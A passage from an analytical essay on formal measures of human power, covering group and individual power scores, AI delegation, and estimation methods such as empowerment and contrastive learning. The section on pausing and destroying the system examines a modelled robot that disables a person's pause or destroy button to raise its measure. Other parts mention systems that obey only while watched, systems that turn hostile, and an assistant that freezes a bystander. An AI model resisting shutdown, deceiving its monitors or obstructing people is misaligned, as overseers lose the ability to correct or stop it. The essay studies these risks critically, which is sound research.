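The sum is over people, and I(s) is each person's individual power in state s. The parameter ξ (xi) is greater than 0 and sets how strongly the formula favours people with little power. If two people have 2 bits each and ξ = 1, the sum is ¼ + ¼ = ½, and P = 1. If one has 3 bits and the other has 1, the sum is ⅛ + ½ = ⅝, and P falls to 0.68.

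Five of the axioms behind the formula carry over from individual power. Neutrality, monotonicity and independence now apply to people's scores, so it doesn't matter whose score is whose. The delay axiom covers everyone's capabilities at once, and composition applies only when there is a single person. Three other axioms are new:

- Disempowerment focus: adding a person with unlimited power leaves P unchanged.
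- Inequality aversion: moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises P, provided their order does not reverse.
- Limited trade-off: for two equally powerful people, some losses to one are too large for any gain to the other to make up.

Neutrality, monotonicity, independence and the disempowerment focus imply that P is some function of a sum with one term per person. The delay axiom restricts the form of those terms the most. Multiplying all of a person's capabilities by the same factor subtracts a fixed number of bits from her score, so the ranking of situations must stay the same when that number is subtracted from everyone's score. This allows either a plain sum of the scores or a sum of terms that grow or shrink exponentially with each score. A plain sum would let one person's gain cancel another's equal loss, and growing terms would favour concentrating power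 in a few hands. Either inequality aversion or limited trade-off is enough to rule out both, which leaves the shrinking terms 2^(−ξI). Composition then requires the function of the sum to be a logarithm, as it does for individual power.

The formula weighs the loss of a person's last bit of choice especially heavily. Heitzig and Potham prove that reducing one person from 1 bit to 0 outweighs any gains to as many as 2^ξ − 1 others who started with 1 bit each. With ξ = 1, that is one other person. Two others could make up for the loss, but only if both rose above 2 bits, or if one rose even further to offset a smaller rise by the other. With ξ = 2, the loss outweighs any gains to three others, and with ξ = 3, to seven. For it to outweigh any gains to a million others, ξ would have to be about 20. By contrast, a fall from 10 bits to 9 counts for very little. At ξ = 1, another person's rise from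 1 bit to 1.003 makes up for it.

Heitzig and Potham accept that such strong inequality aversion may seem extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. They designed P as part of an AI system's objective, so this is a judgement about how such a system should treat people. Someone who only wants to describe how much power a population has may not share that judgement.

P also falls whenever the population grows. If n people have I bits each, then P = ξI − log₂ n, so doubling the population lowers P by 1 bit even if nobody loses any power. P rises if the least powerful person dies. To compare a country at two dates, it would be better to add log₂ n back, which replaces the sum over people with an average. But using the average violates the disempowerment focus, because adding an all-powerful person would raise the score. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics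 to arise in very large settings, but don't resolve them.

### Three people and three decisions

Suppose three people decide three yes-or-no matters by majority vote. There are eight possible combinations of results, such as yes, no, yes. If all three vote the same way on each matter, they can force any of the eight, so as a group they have log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power.

To score one of them, we treat all eight combinations as equally likely to be the others' goals, so the other two in effect vote at random. She then gets her wish on any one matter with probability 0.75, and on all three with probability 0.75³ ≈ 0.42. If we ignore discounting and take the eight combinations as the goal family, her individual power at ζ = 2 is

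I = log₂(8 × 0.42²) ≈ 0.51 bits.

The other two have the same score, so at ξ = 1,

P = −log₂(3 × 2^(−0.51)) ≈ −1.08.

We now change the rule but keep the people and the decisions the same. In each arrangement below, the group could still force all eight combinations if everyone cooperated.

| Who decides | Group | Each person | P at ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority on every matter | 3 bits | 0.51 bits | −1.08 |
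| All three must agree for a yes | 3 bits | 0.26 bits | −1.32 |
| Each person decides one matter | 3 bits | −1 bit | −2.58 |
| One person decides everything | 3 bits | 3, −3 and −3 bits | −4.01 |

The group score is the same under majority rule and dictatorship. It measures collective power in Mann's sense, while the individual scores show how that power is distributed. P reflects this distribution and is lowest under dictatorship.

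Letting each person decide one matter outright seems fair, but the scores in the third row are negative because the goals cover all three matters, and each person has only an even chance of getting what she wants on each of the two that others decide. If the matters are private, such as what each person wears, we might count only goals about a person's own matter. Each person then has 1 bit when she decides for herself and 0.17 bits under majority rule, and P is higher when people decide for themselves, at −0.58 against −1.41. So whether P is higher under voting or personal freedom depends on which goals we count.

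### What happens in a large electorate

The table below keeps the three matters and majority rule but adds voters.

| Voters | Chance of deciding one matter | Individual power | P at ξ = 1 | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.51 bits | −1.08 | 3 bits |
| 11 | 0.25 | −1.10 bits | −4.55 | 3 bits |
| 101 | 0.08 | −2.34 bits | −9.00 | 3 bits |
| 1,000,001 | 0.0008 | −2.99 bits | −22.92 | 3 bits |

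Individual power approaches −3 bits, the score for someone who watches three coin tosses. P falls faster because the population is growing too. The group's score stays at 3 bits.

This makes P nearly useless for detecting when an election has been abolished. If three coin tosses replaced the vote of 1,000,001 people, each person's score would fall by only 0.007 bits, and so would P. If an administrator who always made the same three decisions took over, each person's score would rise by 3 bits, to 0, because one combination of decisions would now be certain. P would rise from −22.92 to −19.93. Including the present state among everyone's goals, as Heitzig and Potham's coverage condition requires, makes the individual scores positive but doesn't change how the three arrangements rank. The group's score correctly falls in both cases, from 3 bits to −3 with the coins and to 0 with the administrator.

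Adding up everyone's empowerment, the amount of information that a person's actions can carry into the future, is one way to try to avoid the problem, but the total can only show whether anybody's choices matter, not whose. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) extends empowerment to groups by treating each agent's own actions as a signal and everyone else's as noise. In our voting example, each of the three people has 0.57 bits, for a total of 1.70. With 1,000,001 voters, each person has almost nothing, but the total is still about 1.38 bits. It falls to 0 if coins or the administrator replace the vote, so it does detect that loss of power. But the total for a dictatorship is 3 bits, all of them the dictator's, so by this measure replacing this election with a dictator would more than double the people's power.

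### Would people actually coordinate?

The group score assumes that a million people could agree on one of the eight combinations and then all vote for it. The difference between 3 bits and 1.38 bits comes entirely from that coordination, which many groups can't manage.

Political theorists face the same problem in debates about *republicanism*, the view that people are unfree if others could interfere with them at will, even if they never do. Republicans also say that citizens must be able to control their officials. Thomas Simpson and other critics saw a dilemma. If citizens have this ability merely because they might coordinate, then strangers outside a restaurant are able to stop you from entering for the same reason, and everyone would always be unfree.

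Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, reply that the possibility of coordination isn't enough. On their account, a group is able to stop someone from doing something only if some combination of its members' actions would succeed and the members would choose such a combination if each of them cared enough about the result.

Suppose two people can stop a third from doing something, but only if both contribute. Each loses c by contributing and gains v if they succeed. With c = 1 and v = 3, each ends up 2 better off if both contribute, while anyone who contributes alone loses 1. The pair can stop the third person if each expects the other to contribute, but not if each expects the other to hold back, however large v is. Both patterns are stable, with the same people, wishes and rules. More generally, each person does better by contributing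 if they think the chance that the other will contribute is above c/v, which is one in three here. A group's power may therefore depend on what its members expect of each other, and it could collapse or recover without any change in laws or resources.

In larger groups, each member may also hope that others will do the work when success doesn't need everyone, and strangers seldom know who else cares. Ingham and Lovett point out that the firms in a competitive market could raise a customer's prices if they all produced less, but no firm would do so alone or expect the others to follow. Mann similarly argued that large numbers of people obey small elites because the masses often lack an organisation of their own, while the elite controls the existing ones. He described the masses in this situation as organisationally outflanked.

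Ingham and Lovett's phrase "cared enough" also sets no limit on how much a group's members must care. By their definition, a group has the ability even if its members would act only if they were willing to ruin themselves. They deal with extreme preferences separately, by ignoring those that nobody needs to take into account. If it became common knowledge that your flatmate would not go to prison to keep you indoors, nobody would behave any differently, so you aren't unfree just because he could conceivably be willing to. A numerical score could instead give the members' chance of success at a stated level of caring.

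### Putting the costs of coordination into the score

A group's behaviour model can include how often its members would fail to cooperate, just as a person's includes her mistakes. Suppose each of our three voters intends to follow a common plan but casts the wrong vote one time in ten, independently of the others. Under majority rule, the plan succeeds on each matter with probability 0.972, and the group's score falls from 3 bits to 2.75. Under the unanimity rule, an intended yes succeeds with probability 0.729, and the score falls to 1.84. The group's option set is the same under both rules, but mistakes lower its score much less under majority rule.

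Partial participation can matter more than occasional mistakes. Suppose a hundred workers all want to win a dispute, and will win if at least sixty of them strike. If each joins independently with probability 0.7, the strike succeeds about 99 times in 100. At 0.6 it succeeds about 54 times in 100, and at 0.5 only about 3 times. The workers could guarantee a win in all three cases by acting together. Real strikes would probably succeed or fail more abruptly, because workers' decisions also depend on how many others they expect to join.

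The group's score can easily include delay. If γ = 0.9 and ζ = 2, each year spent organising lowers the score by 0.30 bits, so an electorate that would otherwise score 3 bits would score about zero if it needed ten years to agree on a plan.

A small group that coordinates can gain a lot of power if other people don't. In the electorate of 1,000,001, a bloc of 2,000 people who vote together gets its way on any one matter about 98 per cent of the time if the others vote at random. This gives the bloc 2.80 bits, although it has only one vote in five hundred. To *force* a result whatever the others do, it would need 500,001 members, because a rival bloc could defeat a smaller one. The figure of 2.80 bits assumes random voting, so it greatly overstates the bloc's power if anyone else is organised.

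### Scoring groups directly

In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham suggest a way to include collective power in their framework. One could define collective goals for any group, measure how capable the group is of attaining each one, and combine these capabilities into a group score. P could then depend on the scores of all groups instead of only on those of individuals. They don't develop the idea, but it would address the main weakness of P for measuring democracy, because replacing an election with coin tosses would lower the scores of many groups.

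Scoring every possible group isn't practical, since thirty people can form more than a billion groups. Many of those groups have no shared aims and no means of acting together, so their scores would mostly reflect assumptions about how strangers would cooperate. It would be more useful to score groups that have some way to coordinate, such as electorates, unions and juries, and to model each group's behaviour on how it has acted before. An analyst would still have to decide which groups to include, and including only existing organisations would miss people who could form a new one.

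A group score also does not need to be part of P. An analyst could report it beside the individual scores. Readers could then see when an electorate kept its 3 bits but most members lost their say, as in the change from majority rule to dictatorship. They could also see when individual scores rose because an administrator had become predictable, while the electorate lost its power to choose.

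## Does power exercised through an AI system count as human power?

The residents of a town vote each year on whether to open the swimming pool, whether to hold a market and whether to run a night bus. If they can agree, they can choose any of eight combinations, which gives them 3 bits of power as a group. The town then hands the night bus to an AI system that controls the timetable and the vehicles. Residents still vote on the bus, but their vote is now an instruction to the system.

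The table gives the residents' power in bits by four measures. The reachable score counts the combinations that have any chance of happening, and the forceable score counts the choices residents can secure whatever the system does. Group power applies Heitzig and Potham's formula for individual power to the residents as a whole, with ζ = 2, no discounting and the eight combinations as the possible goals.

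| Who decides about the bus | Reachable | Forceable | Empowerment | Group power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The residents | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A system that always obeys them | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| A system that obeys 9 times in 10 | 3 | 2 | 2.53 | 2.70 |
| A system that always makes the same choice | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A system that tosses a coin | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

When the system always obeys, only the forceable score falls. Residents get whichever combination they vote for, so all eight remain reachable, the votes carry 3 bits of information into the result, and each of the eight goals has a capability of 1. But the system could refuse, so strictly speaking, residents can no longer force any complete combination, since each one includes a decision about the bus. They can still force any of the four combinations of pool and market, which is a choice of 2 bits.

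A system that obeys 9 times in 10, and otherwise does the opposite, adds 0.53 bits of empowerment to the 2 bits from the pool and the market. Each goal has a capability of 0.9, so group power is log₂(8 × 0.9²) ≈ 2.70 bits. The forceable score stays at 2 because it already allows for a system that never obeys.

If the system runs the bus every year regardless of the vote, four of the eight combinations disappear and every score is 2 bits. Residents who want the bus still get it, but only by luck in Barry's sense. If the system tosses a coin instead, all eight combinations are reachable again, but residents still have no say over the bus, so their empowerment stays at 2 bits. Group power falls to log₂(8 × ¼) = 1 bit because the formula also deducts for unpredictability, even though residents control as much as they did when the bus always ran.

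The power residents exercise through the system is their empowerment minus their forceable score. This difference is 1 bit if the system always obeys, 0.53 bits if it obeys 9 times in 10, and 0 if it ignores them. If the town also handed the pool and the market to obedient systems, empowerment would stay at 3 bits, but the forceable score would fall to 0.

### Delegation as an extension of power

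People often get what they want through somebody else's work. In *Capability and Freedom*, the political philosopher Philip Pettit (2001) defended Sen against G. A. Cohen's charge that Sen valued only what people achieve by their own active choices. Pettit distinguishes decisive choice from decisive preference, which determines what happens even when someone else makes the choice. In one of Sen's examples, doctors withhold a treatment because their unconscious patient had not wanted it. In another, the police prevent street crime because citizens want them to, and Pettit adds that if the police stopped doing so, citizens would force them to change their ways.

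An agent has to do what I want because I want it, not by coincidence. Pettit describes several arrangements that meet this condition. The agent may follow my current wishes or my past instructions, or he may guess what I want, knowing that I will dismiss him if he guesses badly. I may also accept an arrangement and step in only when it stops giving me what I want, which Pettit calls virtual control.

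On this view, residents with an obedient system still have 3 bits, and whether the forceable score falls depends on who counts as a member of the group. Suppose a human dispatcher used to run the night bus. If he counts as a resident, the residents could force all eight combinations, or 3 bits, by acting together, but if we leave him out, the others could force only 2 bits, because he might have refused. Replacing him with a machine therefore lowers the score only if we counted him and don't count the machine. There are reasons to count him and not the machine, since he lived in the town and had to put up with its decisions. But a resident who only wants a bus tonight is no worse off with an equally reliable machine.

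We also have to decide whether to count the firm that supplies the system. If the firm can make the system do anything, the residents and the firm together can still force all eight combinations. In that case the residents now depend on the firm, but humans as a whole have lost no forceable outcomes.

Delegation can also create power that nobody had before. Bales points out that one party can gain power to do things without another losing any. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich while also enabling her patients to do more. Suppose the town could never find enough drivers for a night bus. Its residents then had 2 forceable bits before delegating, and an obedient system raises their empowerment to 3 bits without taking anything away. The table's scores for an obedient system therefore represent a gain for this town, but a town that used to run its own buses would lose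 forceable outcomes.

Following old instructions is a weaker form of delegation. Bales remarks that even an extinct humanity might in a sense direct civilisation if AI systems carried out a plan people had left behind. If the town's system still follows a vote from ten years ago, residents had 1 bit of power over the bus then and have none now. Doctors can reasonably follow an unconscious patient's past wishes because the patient can't revise them, but residents can revise theirs, so they need a system that responds to what they might want today.

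A system could also obey every vote while writing most of the advice that residents read before voting. None of the four measures would detect this influence, just as a list of attainable outcomes doesn't show when a campaign has changed what people want. Bales doesn't classify such influence over beliefs and preferences as disenfranchisement, but thinks it raises similar issues.

### Power that depends on someone's favour

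Pettit sets two further conditions for freedom. First, my preference must be decisive whatever I happen to prefer. Otherwise I could make myself free just by learning to want what I can already get, as a prisoner could by coming to like prison. Second, my preference must be decisive whether or not somebody more powerful is well disposed toward me. Otherwise I could make myself free by flattering my master.

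A system that always runs the bus fails the first condition, and its scores for empowerment and group power reflect this. An obedient system that could stop obeying fails the second condition, but only the forceable score reflects that failure.

Pettit illustrates the second condition with an oil-rich ruler who decides, perhaps on a whim, to spend his fortune on his poor subjects. He offers them food, teachers, medical treatment abroad and subsidised helicopters, all of which they can refuse, and he will probably remain generous. Pettit says the subjects have good prospects but lack capabilities in Sen's sense, because nothing binds the ruler to continue. Weighting what they can get by the probability that he stays generous therefore wouldn't answer Pettit's objection. Cohen thought people have access to whatever they actually have, no matter how they came to have it. Pettit suspected that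 Cohen had overlooked cases like this one.

Republicans such as Pettit call this kind of dependence domination. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he says that any degree of it reduces a person's freedom to some extent. It is unclear whether an AI system can dominate anyone in this sense. If it has no wishes of its own, residents depend on the favour of whoever controls it. But Bales argues that AI systems themselves would plausibly dominate people, even without ever using their power, if they became capable and numerous enough and controlled crucial military and economic systems. He allows for exceptions, since AI systems that cared about people might build institutions to restrain the others.

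*Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012) discusses a challenge from Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter, who asked whether their "pure negative" view of freedom explains the harms of domination as well as a separate account of domination would. If people are unfree in proportion to how likely others are to interfere with them, a master who almost never interferes takes away very little freedom. The expected scores in the table are similar, since they deduct nothing for a system that is certain to obey.

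Pettit's second condition would be impossible to satisfy if it required independence from everybody, since any town depends on drivers and engineers who might refuse to work. Pettit accepts that independence comes in degrees, depending on how hard it is for others to impose their will. Republicans also accept a powerful state as long as the people control it, a condition that Lovett and Pettit restate in *Preserving Republican Freedom*. This suggests asking how firmly people control an AI system, which the forceable score alone can't show.

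### Expected and worst-case scores

Empowerment and group power are calculated with the system's behaviour taken as given, so they would stay at 3 bits until people learned that the system was going to disobey. The forceable score is calculated over everything the system could do, so it is 2 bits both for a town whose system has obeyed for thirty years and for one whose system has never obeyed.

A worst-case score also requires a list of what the system can do. We have assumed that it can't interfere with the pool or the market. If it also controlled the town's electricity and could close both, the forceable score might be 0. If engineers installed a mechanical lock that made the bus follow the vote, the score would return to 3. Heitzig and Potham treat binding commitments like such a lock. If an AI system has ruled out an action, they remove that action from the set the system can choose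 from.

We could instead take the worst case among the behaviours that the evidence hasn't excluded. If the system has obeyed 30 orders out of 30, a standard 95 per cent confidence limit allows a failure rate of about 10 per cent, which gives about 2.7 bits of group power. After 300 obeyed orders out of 300, the limit is about 1 per cent and the score is 2.97 bits. This calculation assumes that future orders will resemble past ones, but a system that obeyed only while the stakes were low, or while someone was watching, could produce the same record.

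Someone forecasting next year's bus service needs the expected score, while someone deciding whether to dismiss the last dispatcher also needs the forceable score. I would report both, because a single average doesn't show how much of the residents' power depends on the system.

### Can people take the decision back?

Residents are less dependent on an obedient system if they can replace it. Suppose they have a legal right to take over the bus, the system cannot block them, and the takeover takes three years. They can force only 2 bits within one year, but all 3 within three years. A forceable score therefore needs a time limit, just as a claim that an outcome is steerable does. Three years may be acceptable for a night bus but is much too long for a hospital.

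The right to take back control is of little use if the system can obstruct it. A court order to hand over the buses doesn't help if the court's officers rely on the same system. Handing over several institutions can therefore be riskier than examining each one separately would suggest. A town might be able to take back its buses while its police and payments still worked independently, but be unable to take back anything once all three depended on one system.

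Residents also need the skills to run the service. Suppose they have taken the bus back, but their attempts to run it at night succeed only half the time. The four combinations without a bus still have a capability of 1, because leaving the bus in the garage takes no training. The four with a bus have a capability of 0.5, so group power is log₂(4 + 4 × 0.25) ≈ 2.32 bits. If attempts succeeded only one time in ten, group power would be 2.01 bits, and the town would have recovered almost none of the decision in practice, even though it formally controlled all of it.

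The threat of dismissal restrains an agent only if people would carry it out. If taking the bus back would leave the town without a service for a year, residents might tolerate a system that ignored their vote for a month or two, and whoever controlled the system could depart from their wishes for that long. As with Ingham and Lovett's test, a useful answer would give the residents' chance of success at a stated level of hardship.

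### Assuming that the system will fail

If an AI system designed to increase human power is certain that it will always obey, it has no reason to keep human dispatchers trained, because residents have 3 bits of power with or without the dispatchers. Heitzig and Potham therefore propose forcing the system to assume a small chance, at every step, that it will stop working, start acting at random or begin to minimise human power.

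For the first kind of failure, they suggest a rate greater than 1 − γ per step, where γ is the system's discount factor. With γ = 0.995, the rate would have to exceed 0.5 per cent. They don't explain this condition, but a much lower rate would put most failures so far in the future that the system would largely ignore them. To represent a system that turns hostile, they add a "corrupted" marker to its model of the world. While it is on, this marker reverses the sign of the human-power score, so the system has to plan for a later version of itself that tries to lower the score.

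Suppose the town's obedient system has a 1 per cent chance each year of failing permanently, and nobody can repair or replace it. The next table gives the residents' expected group power over decisions made in a given future year, ignoring discounting.

| Years from now | System stops, so no bus runs | System decides at random | System works against residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.86 bits | 2.86 bits | 2.71 bits |
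| 50 | 2.45 bits | 2.37 bits | 1.55 bits |
| 100 | 2.18 bits | 1.90 bits | 0.10 bits |

If the system fails by stopping, the score approaches 2 bits, as it would if the system always made the same choice. If it fails by deciding at random, the score approaches 1 bit, as with the coin toss. If the system turns hostile, the score keeps falling, because we assume it finds out what residents want and does the opposite. The score drops below 2 bits even though residents still decide about the pool and the market, because every goal in the family also specifies what happens to the bus. The forceable score is clearer for this worst case because it counts what residents still control.

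Keeping dispatchers now makes a difference. If they could take over as soon as the system stopped, residents would have 3 bits after fifty years instead of 2.45. Quick recovery also helps if the system turns hostile. If this happens on average once per hundred years of service, residents have 2.97 bits in the long run when they need one year to restore control each time, and 2.72 bits when they need ten.

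The result depends heavily on the assumed failure rate, which Heitzig and Potham chose to shape a system's behaviour, not as an estimate. An analyst measuring a town's power could repeat the calculation with several rates. The difference between towns with and without dispatchers would have the same sign at any rate above zero, though its size would change. My table also understates how much power people would lose under a hostile system, because a system trying to minimise human power would probably interfere with more than the buses.

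### Pausing and destroying the system

A system designed to increase human power might still refuse to let people destroy it. Heitzig and Potham show this with a robot that helps one person. The robot can enable or disable two buttons, one that lets her pause and restart it and one that lets her destroy it. She has y bits of power while the robot is helping her and only x bits otherwise. Each working button adds 1 bit, because her possible goals include having the robot paused or running, and destroyed or intact. The robot assumes that she will pause it with probability p whenever she can, and destroy it with probability q whenever she can.

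A pause button therefore gives her 1 bit while it works, but she loses y − x bits while a pause lasts. If all bits counted equally, the robot would enable the button when p(y − x) was less than about 1. In Heitzig and Potham's simulation, where y = 100, x = 90 and the robot's discount factor is 0.99, the robot allows pausing if p is below roughly 1 in 11. Destruction makes the loss permanent, so with p = 0.05 the robot leaves the destroy button working only if q is less than about 1 in 1,000.

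The simulation seems to use a different formula from the rest of the paper. Heitzig and Potham's long-term measure adds up a penalty for each future moment. With their parameters set to 1, the penalty for having y bits should be 2^(−y), so every lost bit doubles it. The proof uses 1/y instead, so losing 10 bits out of 100 raises the penalty only slightly. With the paper's own formula, I get a threshold for pausing of about 1 in 1,000, not 1 in 11. The robot still allows pauses when they are rare enough or do little harm, but in far fewer cases than the simulation suggests.

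The robot's reasons are also troubling from Pettit's point of view. The more the person depends on it, the greater y − x becomes and the less willing it is to be paused. It also lets her have a button only if it expects her to use it rarely. Once it has disabled the destroy button, she can't force an outcome in which the robot is gone, even though her expected power is higher by the robot's measure. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their system may sometimes refuse to be paused or destroyed. They leave open whether that is undesirable, since the system refuses only when refusing increases the measure.

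In this model, p and q don't depend on how the robot behaves, and the robot never malfunctions. Real people would be more likely to press the button when something had gone wrong. Heitzig and Potham don't add their assumed failures to this example, but doing so could reverse the result. Suppose the robot has a 1 per cent chance at each step of turning permanently hostile and leaving the person with no power. If we count all bits equally and ignore those from the buttons, her discounted average without a destroy button is about 50 bits. Destroying the robot immediately would leave her with 90 bits. A robot that accounted for this risk would do better to leave the destroy button working, however likely she was to press it.

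## How have these quantities been estimated?

We made up the probabilities behind the scores for the towns and the robot. Scoring a real person's power requires finding out what each of her actions would lead to. A goal-based score also requires finding out how she would act if she wanted something else. Researchers have so far done this mostly in small artificial worlds, with programs in place of people.

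### Exact calculation

In a small model, a computer can calculate these quantities by *backward induction*, starting at the end and working backward. In the first town, for example, the residents' chance of getting the firm is 0.8 at the last of the three annual votes, 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 at the vote before, and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.96 = 0.992 at the first. The calculation for each vote uses only the result for the next vote, so the computer doesn't have to trace every possible history.

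Heitzig and Potham compute their whole measure this way in small models, repeating the calculation for every person, goal and action in each state. The method works if no state can occur twice, which we can ensure by including the date in the state. If states can recur, the equations for people's behaviour may have more than one solution, and the score may depend on which one we pick.

Empowerment needs a further search, because it is a maximum over all the ways of mixing the available actions. The *Blahut–Arimoto algorithm* finds this maximum by repeated adjustment:

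1. Start with any mix that includes every action, such as taking each equally often, and work out the overall probability P(s) of each outcome s.
2. Give each action a a score for how much its results differ from that overall pattern, D(a) = Σ P(s|a) log₂ [P(s|a)/P(s)].
3. Multiply each action's share of the mix by 2^D(a), rescale the shares so they add up to 1, and go back to step 1 with the new mix.

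If the first town's residents cast each of their four votes equally often, the vote for a town meeting scores 2 bits, because nothing else produces a meeting. The vote for the firm scores 1.31 bits and the other two votes just under 0.9 bits each. The adjustment raises the meeting's share from 25 to 39 per cent. At every round, the true maximum lies between the average score and the highest score. This range is 1.26 to 2 bits at the start and 1.34 to 1.42 after one adjustment, and it narrows toward the 1.35 bits we used earlier. For the 50,000 states in their random environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ran the algorithm until the range was about a hundred-millionth of a bit wide.

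Exact methods soon become impractical. A town described by ten yes-or-no features has 1,024 possible states, but one described by fifty has more than a million billion.

### Sampling possible futures

A simulator can produce typical futures even when nobody could list them all. An analyst can run it many times for each action and use the share of runs that end in each outcome to estimate that outcome's probability.

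Estimating influence from counts of outcomes makes people look more influential than they are when there are too few runs. Suppose two buttons do nothing, and a coin toss decides whether a lamp goes on. Someone presses each button once. Half the time the two results differ, and the estimated influence is 1 bit. Otherwise it is 0, so the estimate averages 0.5 bits, although the true influence is 0. With a hundred presses of each button, the average error falls to about 0.004 bits. More actions and more outcomes require more runs.

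To estimate individual power with ζ = 2, the analyst has to estimate a person's capability for a goal from many runs first and then square it. Squaring each run's result before averaging gives the wrong value, because a run counts as 1 if it attains the goal and 0 if it doesn't, and squaring leaves both numbers unchanged. If the capability is 0.5, the average of the squared results is also 0.5, but the correct value is 0.25.

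### What an assistant does to a bystander

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Claire Yang and three colleagues used sampling to study people whom an AI assistant affects but isn't trying to help. They built five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes, and put a user, a bystander and an assistant in each grid. The user and the bystander are path-planning programs that move to a goal square, collect a reward and get a new goal. The assistant learns by trial and error to help only the user.

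The team measured *effective empowerment*, which is how much information a person's actions give about the future when she behaves in a given way, without searching for the mix of actions that would maximize it. At each step of a run, they estimated how much information the bystander's actions gave about her position three steps later, and they added up these amounts over the run. They did the same with a *reference policy*, an assistant that picks its actions at random. If the bystander's total is lower with the trained assistant than with the random one, the trained assistant has disempowered her.

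They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and trained each kind in two ways. One version maximised the user's effective empowerment, and the other tried to infer the user's goal and help her reach it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Helps with the user's inferred goal |
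|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The training objective made a large difference for the two stronger assistants but no significant difference for the two weaker ones. The team attributes the 96 per cent to the assistant's focus on the user's goal, which leads it to treat the bystander's movements as interference and freeze her. The empowerment-maximising assistant already assumes that the bystander moves at random when it calculates the user's prospects, so it gains less by stopping her. A more capable assistant was not always worse for the bystander. Among the empowerment-maximising assistants, the rate fell from 56 to 31 per cent when the assistant could move any box instead of only those next to it, perhaps because it had more ways to help the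 user without obstructing anyone.

The choice of reference policy affects these rates a good deal. The policy called "no assistance" is a random assistant that keeps shifting boxes around. In one layout, the bystander starts out trapped in a corner by a box, and the trained assistant leaves the box where it is because the user's goal never appears there. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes move the box, even though an assistant that did nothing would also have left her trapped.

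The paper defines a loss as any drop in the bystander's empowerment, however small. If the table follows that definition, random variation would produce a loss in about half the layouts even if the two assistants were equally good for the bystander. The rates of 43, 49 and 56 per cent are then roughly what chance would produce, while 96 per cent is too high for chance to explain. Rates of 31 and 27 per cent would mean that the trained assistant usually left the bystander with more empowerment than the random one did.

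The layouts were also far from a random sample of situations, because the program that generates them traps the user with boxes and tries to keep the remaining boxes off the bystander's path. In a separate set of 110 layouts, which varied the positions of a key and the goals, an empowerment-maximising assistant disempowered the bystander in 106. The team then trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user collected less reward.

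The paper's computation also differs from its formal definition. In the definition, the trained assistant keeps acting as trained during the three steps over which the bystander's influence is measured, but in the published algorithm everyone except the bystander moves at random during those steps. The estimates therefore depend on where the assistant has left the boxes and the people, but not on how it would respond to the bystander's next move. An assistant that shut a door every time she approached it could look harmless until it had shut the door.

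The experiment shows that an assistant can reduce a bystander's influence without anyone intending it, and that the size of the reduction depends on what the assistant was trained to do. It does not estimate how often this happens to people.

### Learned approximations

Counting works only if the same state comes up repeatedly. When states are images or text, hardly any repeat, so researchers have turned to quantities that are easier to compute.

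Du and colleagues (2020) wanted a robot to assist people by increasing their empowerment. According to Heitzig and Potham, Du's team replaced empowerment with the spread of the final states that a person would reach by acting at random. This measure is quick to calculate, but it can't separate the person's influence from chance. A passenger whose driver decided every turn by tossing a coin could end up in many different places, and so would get a high score.

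Myers and colleagues (2024) instead used *contrastive learning*. A neural network sees a situation, an action and several possible futures, only one of which actually followed, and it learns to pick out the real one. To do this well, it has to learn how much more likely the action makes each future. A companion network does the same task without seeing the action, and the difference between their two scores estimates

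log₂ [P(future | situation, action) / P(future | situation)].

The average of this quantity is the effective empowerment. Suppose the user of the switch that obeys 9 times in 10 chooses each position half the time. When the switch obeys, the result is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely given her choice as it is overall, so the quantity is 0.85 bits. When it fails, the ratio is 0.2 and the quantity is −2.32 bits. The average is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 ≈ 0.53 bits, the same as the switch's empowerment. The method doesn't require listing the states, so it can also handle futures that are long passages of text.

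The two figures agree because the user happens to mix her choices in the best way. If she always left the switch on, her effective empowerment would be 0 bits. An estimate from people's actual behaviour leaves out any power they don't use, however good the network is.

For goal-based scores, Heitzig and Potham propose learning in two phases. In the first, a program learns from simulated experience how each person would act for each possible goal. In the second, it keeps that behaviour fixed and learns how often the person achieves each goal, while the AI system learns its policy. To avoid adding up every goal at every step, the program picks one at random, squares the person's learned capability for that goal (for ζ = 2) and multiplies by the number of goals, which gives the right total on average. Heitzig and Potham expect the first phase to settle on stable values, but are less sure about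 the second, because the AI system's behaviour and the person's capabilities keep changing each other.

They tested this on the small grid in which a robot fetches a key and unlocks a door for one person. The program could store its estimates in plain tables, without neural networks. The robot succeeded five times out of five, but it only had to rank a few actions correctly to do so, so this result doesn't show that the scores themselves were accurate. In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham leave scalable estimation and empirical validation to a companion paper. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also mention a companion manuscript, but it covers what AI systems would do if they maximised these measures.

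### Agents that use language

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) applied contrastive learning to programs that act by reading and writing text. It examined whether empowerment could indicate how capable these agents are without anyone having to design test tasks.

The first tests used a grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three rods. Both are small enough to check by direct counting. The learned estimates ranked states in much the same order as the exact ones, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94 (1 would be perfect agreement). A language model then reworded the state descriptions, so that the same state could appear as "agent is located at x=2,y=1" or in some other form. Direct counting treated each wording as a new state, and its typical error was 0.30 bits in the grid and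 0.44 in the tower, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 for the learned estimates.

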